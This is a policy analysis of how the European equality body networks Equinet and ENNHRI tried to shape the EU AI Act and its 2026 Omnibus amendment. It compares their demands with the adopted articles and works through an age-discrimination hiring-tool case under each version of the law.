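Parliament wanted to ban live biometric identification in public spaces, such as facial recognition by street cameras. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) lists two further bans, one on systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, and one on biometric identification from recordings, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's permission.

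The governments wanted fewer restrictions on the police. The Commission's draft already allowed live identification for a few purposes, such as finding missing children or preventing a terrorist attack. The Council kept exceptions for cases where the police strictly need it, and said other changes were needed to keep operational data confidential.

Equinet and ENNHRI considered the proposed exceptions disproportionate and saw no compelling evidence that the technology helps public order or national security. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, limits on rights must be necessary and proportionate, so a government that wants an exception should be able to show that the technology works. Equinet and ENNHRI's own evidence was mixed, since they cited reports on facial recognition from France and the EU Fundamental Rights Agency but also a Dutch example about anti-cheating software, which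 has little to do with policing.

Predictive policing uses data to forecast who will offend or where. One compromise would have added it to the ban on social scoring, but only where police acted on a solely automated prediction. The networks argued that this would miss most of the harm. People tend to trust a computer's output, so an officer who confirms a prediction may add little scrutiny, and the police will still return to the neighbourhoods that past records overrepresent. The networks therefore wanted a separate ban that covered administrative as well as criminal offences.

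### Civil society's parallel campaign

On 12 July 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023), 150 civil society organisations issued their own statement on the trilogues. Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* lists 150 signatories, including at least two duplicates. Neither Equinet nor ENNHRI is among them, though the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice signed again.

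Like Equinet, the organisations called for impact assessments by public and private deployers, complaints from public-interest organisations without a named victim and, from November, a return to the Commission's version of Article 6. On other points they went further than Equinet. They wanted deployers to publish every assessment and register every use of a high-risk system. They called for a ban without exceptions on biometric identification in public spaces, opposed the Council's exemption for national security and demanded bans on several uses of AI in migration control. They did not mention equality bodies, so they left Equinet to address the wording of the access power and the duty to cooperate with these bodies.

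The tone also differed. The civil society organisations told negotiators not to give in to lobbying by large technology companies, while Equinet and ENNHRI offered to help negotiators find common ground. On 8 December, as the final talks continued, 70 organisations and 34 experts published an open letter, reproduced in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). Equinet did not sign this letter either, but the signatories named the networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions among the supporters of Parliament's bans.

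## What the 2024 law adopted, and what was changed in 2026

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), met several of Equinet's demands on access to information and complaints. Lawmakers refused most of its demands to give equality bodies a say in decisions. In the table, "partly" means that lawmakers adopted a narrower version of the demand.

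| Demand, 2022–2023 | Adopted article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in accessible language and format | 77(1) | Adopted |
| No jurisdiction limit on access | 77(1) | Refused |
| Testing also when documents are unclear | 77(3) | Refused |
| Notice of risks to fundamental rights, with full cooperation | 73(7), 79(2) | Adopted |
| Power for equality bodies to require corrections | 79(2) | Refused |
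| Consultation of equality bodies during enforcement | 82(1) | Partly: in one situation |
| FRIAs by public and private deployers | 27 | Partly: few private deployers |
| A hearing for equality bodies during the FRIA | 27 | Refused |
| Complaints by equality bodies | 85 | Adopted |
| Duty to investigate complaints or report the outcome | 85 | Refused |
| Explanation of decisions | 86 | Partly: high-risk systems only |
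| Collective redress beyond consumer law | 110 | Refused |
| No high-risk filter | 6(3) | Partly: no exemption for profiling |
| Bans on biometric surveillance and predictive policing | 5 | Partly: with exceptions |
| Independent checks of all general-purpose models | 53, 55 | Refused |
| Equality duties for all developers and users | None | Refused |

### The wording of Article 77(1)

Equinet's influence is clearest in Article 77(1), the access power that began as draft Article 64(3). The table compares the phrases that Equinet (2023) proposed in July with the two institutions' texts and the 2024 law, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 77*.

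| Point | Council and Parliament | Equinet, July 2023 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights concerned | Council only: "including the right to non-discrimination" | Same as Council | Same as Council |
| Form of the documents | Nothing | "in accessible language and format" | "in accessible language and format" |
| Necessity | "for the fulfilment of the competences under their mandate" | "for effectively fulfilling their mandate" | "for effectively fulfilling their mandates" |
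| Limit | "within the limits of their jurisdiction" | Nothing | "within the limits of their jurisdiction" |

Two phrases in the law appear in neither institution's text but match Equinet's proposal, apart from one plural. A negotiator probably took them from Equinet or from someone who had made the same proposal. ENNHRI, for instance, had published its own position on the Act. Because the trilogues were closed, the public record does not show who introduced the phrases.

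Equinet may have supplied the additions to Article 77, but the power itself was already in the Commission's draft. *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a legal commentary by Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), counts the accessible format among "minor additions" that clarify and strengthen the text.

The law kept the jurisdiction limit that Equinet wanted to delete, and which bodies benefit still depends largely on national law. In Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Austrian government considers that a body on the Article 77 list must already have supervisory or enforcement powers under national legislation. An equality body that only advises victims could fail that test.

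### Notice, cooperation and complaints

When a provider reports a serious incident involving a breach of fundamental rights obligations, Article 73(7) requires the market surveillance authority to inform the bodies on the Article 77 list. Under Article 79(2), an authority that identifies a risk to fundamental rights must also inform these bodies and cooperate fully with them. The duties to inform were already in the Commission's draft, while the duty to cooperate fully was in the Parliament text that Equinet had asked negotiators to keep. The negotiators dropped the part of that text that would have let equality bodies require a correction, withdrawal or recall.

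The Act requires an authority to consult the relevant Article 77 body in one situation, when a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. Under Article 82, the authority must do so before it orders the company to act. This partly addresses Equinet's fear of contradictory findings.

Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler doubt that Article 77 bodies will use their powers much, because providers must report problems to the market surveillance authority rather than to those bodies. Article 73(7) narrows this gap only if the provider first recognises and reports discrimination by its own product.

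Negotiators followed the Council on complaints. Article 85 allows any natural or legal person to complain to the market surveillance authority about an infringement, so an equality body can complain without an identifiable victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it has no duty to investigate or to tell the complainant the outcome.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system as the basis for a decision that has significant adverse effects on them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 26(11) also requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A rejected applicant may first learn from this notice that software was involved.

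Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that organisations can enforce through the EU's directive on representative actions, which covers only the collective interests of consumers. Equinet and ENNHRI had objected to this limit.

### Impact assessments, the filter and the bans

The final FRIA requirement covers far fewer private companies than Parliament wanted and exempts ordinary private employers. Article 27, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, applies it to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

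Deployers that fall under the article must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, the likely harms, the human oversight and what they will do if the harms occur. The law dropped Parliament's proposal that deployers stop if they cannot produce a plan to reduce the harm. They must notify the market surveillance authority of the results but need not consult anyone. A recital suggests involving affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but does not name equality bodies.

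The 2024 law kept the high-risk filter, with conditions. A provider may exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares a human assessment or performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, which rules out an exemption for software that scores applicants on their likely performance. Providers must document the exemption and register the system, and the authority can overrule them. These conditions meet much of Equinet's objection for hiring tools, although the provider still decides first whether a system is exempt.

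Article 5 bans police use of live facial recognition in public spaces but keeps exceptions for searching for certain victims, preventing serious threats and finding suspects of listed crimes. It also bans systems that use biometric data to infer race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban on predictive policing has its own provision, as Equinet and ENNHRI had asked, but it covers only predictions about individuals that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Forecasts about neighbourhoods and predictions about administrative offences remain legal.

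Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training content, though these duties are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and take measures against risks, including harm to fundamental rights. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than a certain amount of computation. It does not require an independent examiner for either group of models.

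### Bias in the data

Article 10 contains the Act's most direct rules against discriminatory software, which cover the data used to build high-risk systems. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for. For example, a company that trains a hiring tool on its past recruits would have to check whether it had hired few older people and whether the tool repeated that pattern.

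Some of these checks need information that companies may not normally use. To find out whether a tool rejects more applicants from ethnic minorities, someone has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR treats as a special category of data, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do, protect the data against misuse and delete them afterwards. (Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider never needed this exception to compare results for women and men.)

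Equinet can claim little credit for Article 10. The Commission's draft already required data to be examined for bias and included the exception for sensitive data, and Equinet did not ask to change either provision in its 2022 and 2023 recommendations. Still, for providers of high-risk systems, Article 10 works much like the preventive duty Equinet had proposed.

The article does not define "sufficiently representative" or set an acceptable difference between groups. Technical standards are meant to supply such detail, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, assigned the drafting to their Joint Technical Committee 21. Equinet obtained its own liaison seat on the committee and described itself as the only organisation with dedicated legal expertise on equality to have one (Equinet, 2024). It joined projects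 on bias, fundamental rights impact assessment, risk management, trustworthiness and conformity assessment.

This standards work could matter more than some of the amendments, because most providers of listed systems assess themselves and will look to the standard for instructions. If the standard required only overall accuracy, a tool that performs badly for older applicants could pass. But discrimination law has no single numerical threshold that engineers could copy, and liaison organisations can comment on drafts but national standards bodies vote on them. In early 2024, Equinet expected the drafting to finish by April 2025, but the standards were late, and the delay became one of the arguments for amending the Act.

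### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a programme to simplify digital law. Parliament and Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to *AI Omnibus* (2026), a critical commentary by the civil society organisation ECNL. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

Under the amended Article 77, when equality bodies use the Act to request documents, they ask the market surveillance authority instead of companies. The authority must grant access "without undue delay" and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. According to the recitals, the change clarifies who can use the article and strengthens cooperation between authorities.

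Equinet and ENNHRI had opposed the change in a joint statement of 12 March 2026. The Dutch human rights institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens, attached the statement to its submission to the Dutch Senate, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The two networks expected delays, filtered information and dependence on an authority that might lack the staff or the will to help. They also thought the change might conflict with Article 8 of the 2024 directive on equality bodies, which requires effective rights of access to the information needed to establish discrimination. Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) made a similar objection in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, warning of friction, delay and "procedural gatekeeping".

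The adopted text partly addresses this criticism. It protects the powers and independence of Article 77 bodies, and a recital confirms that they may still approach companies directly where national or other EU law allows it. Having to go through the market surveillance authority therefore hinders equality bodies most where they lack this power, although the 2024 directive should make such cases rarer. It may even help a body that cannot punish a refusal, because the authority can put more pressure on the company.

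Other changes to Article 77 favour equality bodies. The law now gives them access to "information" as well as documentation, in machine-readable form, and paragraph 1 no longer limits access to high-risk systems on the Annex III list. As worded, this should let an equality body obtain a provider's reasons for declaring its own system harmless. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration of such self-exempted systems, a change the two networks also opposed. Lawmakers kept the registration but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale, which will make it harder for outsiders to tell which exemptions justify a request. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter from April, had criticised both omissions in the negotiating positions.

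The new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5) and extends the permission to use sensitive data for bias correction to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Lawmakers reasoned that deployers can also cause bias and that bias also occurs outside high-risk systems. Equinet and ENNHRI broadly supported the extension but feared that companies would routinely collect sensitive data without reducing discrimination. They asked for the old safeguards, including strict necessity, and the final text applies them to everyone. The article permits but does not require the newly covered companies to use sensitive data this way, so an employer can choose not to check whether its software disadvantages a minority.

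Fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) remain compulsory for the same deployers. Under the Omnibus, these deployers can reuse or refer to parts of a data protection impact assessment, and the AI Office is to provide a questionnaire template to simplify the work.

The Omnibus also postpones the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had argued that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Equinet and ENNHRI replied that the legal duties do not depend on voluntary standards, that the Commission could have issued common specifications instead, and that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared. Missing standards make compliance harder, especially for small firms, but they are a weak reason to postpone every duty, since a deployer can describe whom a system will affect without a European standard on bias.

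### A hiring tool under three versions of the law

Suppose a private logistics company uses software to rank job applicants and rejects a 56-year-old with the right experience within minutes. The applicant suspects age discrimination and turns to the national equality body, which the government has listed under Article 77.

Equinet's 2023 wording, together with the Parliament provisions that Equinet wanted to keep, would have required the employer to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using the software and, unless it was a small or medium-sized firm, to seek the equality body's views. The equality body could have requested the FRIA from the employer and the technical documentation from the provider, both in accessible language. If the documentation was too obscure, it could have asked the supervisory authority for a test, perhaps with pairs of applications that differed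 only in the date of birth. Once the authority had identified a risk of discrimination, the equality body could itself have required a correction.

**The 2024 law.** The equality body still writes directly to the provider, but the logistics company has no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to hand over because it is a private employer. The technical documentation must include the system's accuracy for specific groups and measures of potentially discriminatory impacts. If these show that the software ranks older applicants lower, they could help establish the facts that shift the burden of proof. The provider might object that the request exceeds the equality body's jurisdiction. The equality body can ask for a test if the documents are insufficient, although it may have to argue that an unreadable file counts as insufficient. Only the market surveillance authority can order a correction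 under the Act. The equality body must respect confidentiality rules, which may limit what it can pass on to the applicant's lawyer.

Under the amended law, the equality body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which forwards what it holds or asks the provider and employer for what it lacks. If the provider also developed the general-purpose model behind the software, the AI Office supervises the provider, so the request for the provider's files would probably have to go to that office. Testing and corrections work as before, except that the AI Office replaces the national authority in such a case.

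In December 2026, however, the provider may have no such file, because the duty to write one starts only on 2 December 2027. If the software is already on the market by then, the high-risk rules will apply to this private employer's use of it only if its design later changes significantly. As long as those rules do not apply, the equality body has to rely on its powers under national law, for example to ask the employer how many applicants over 50 the software rejected.
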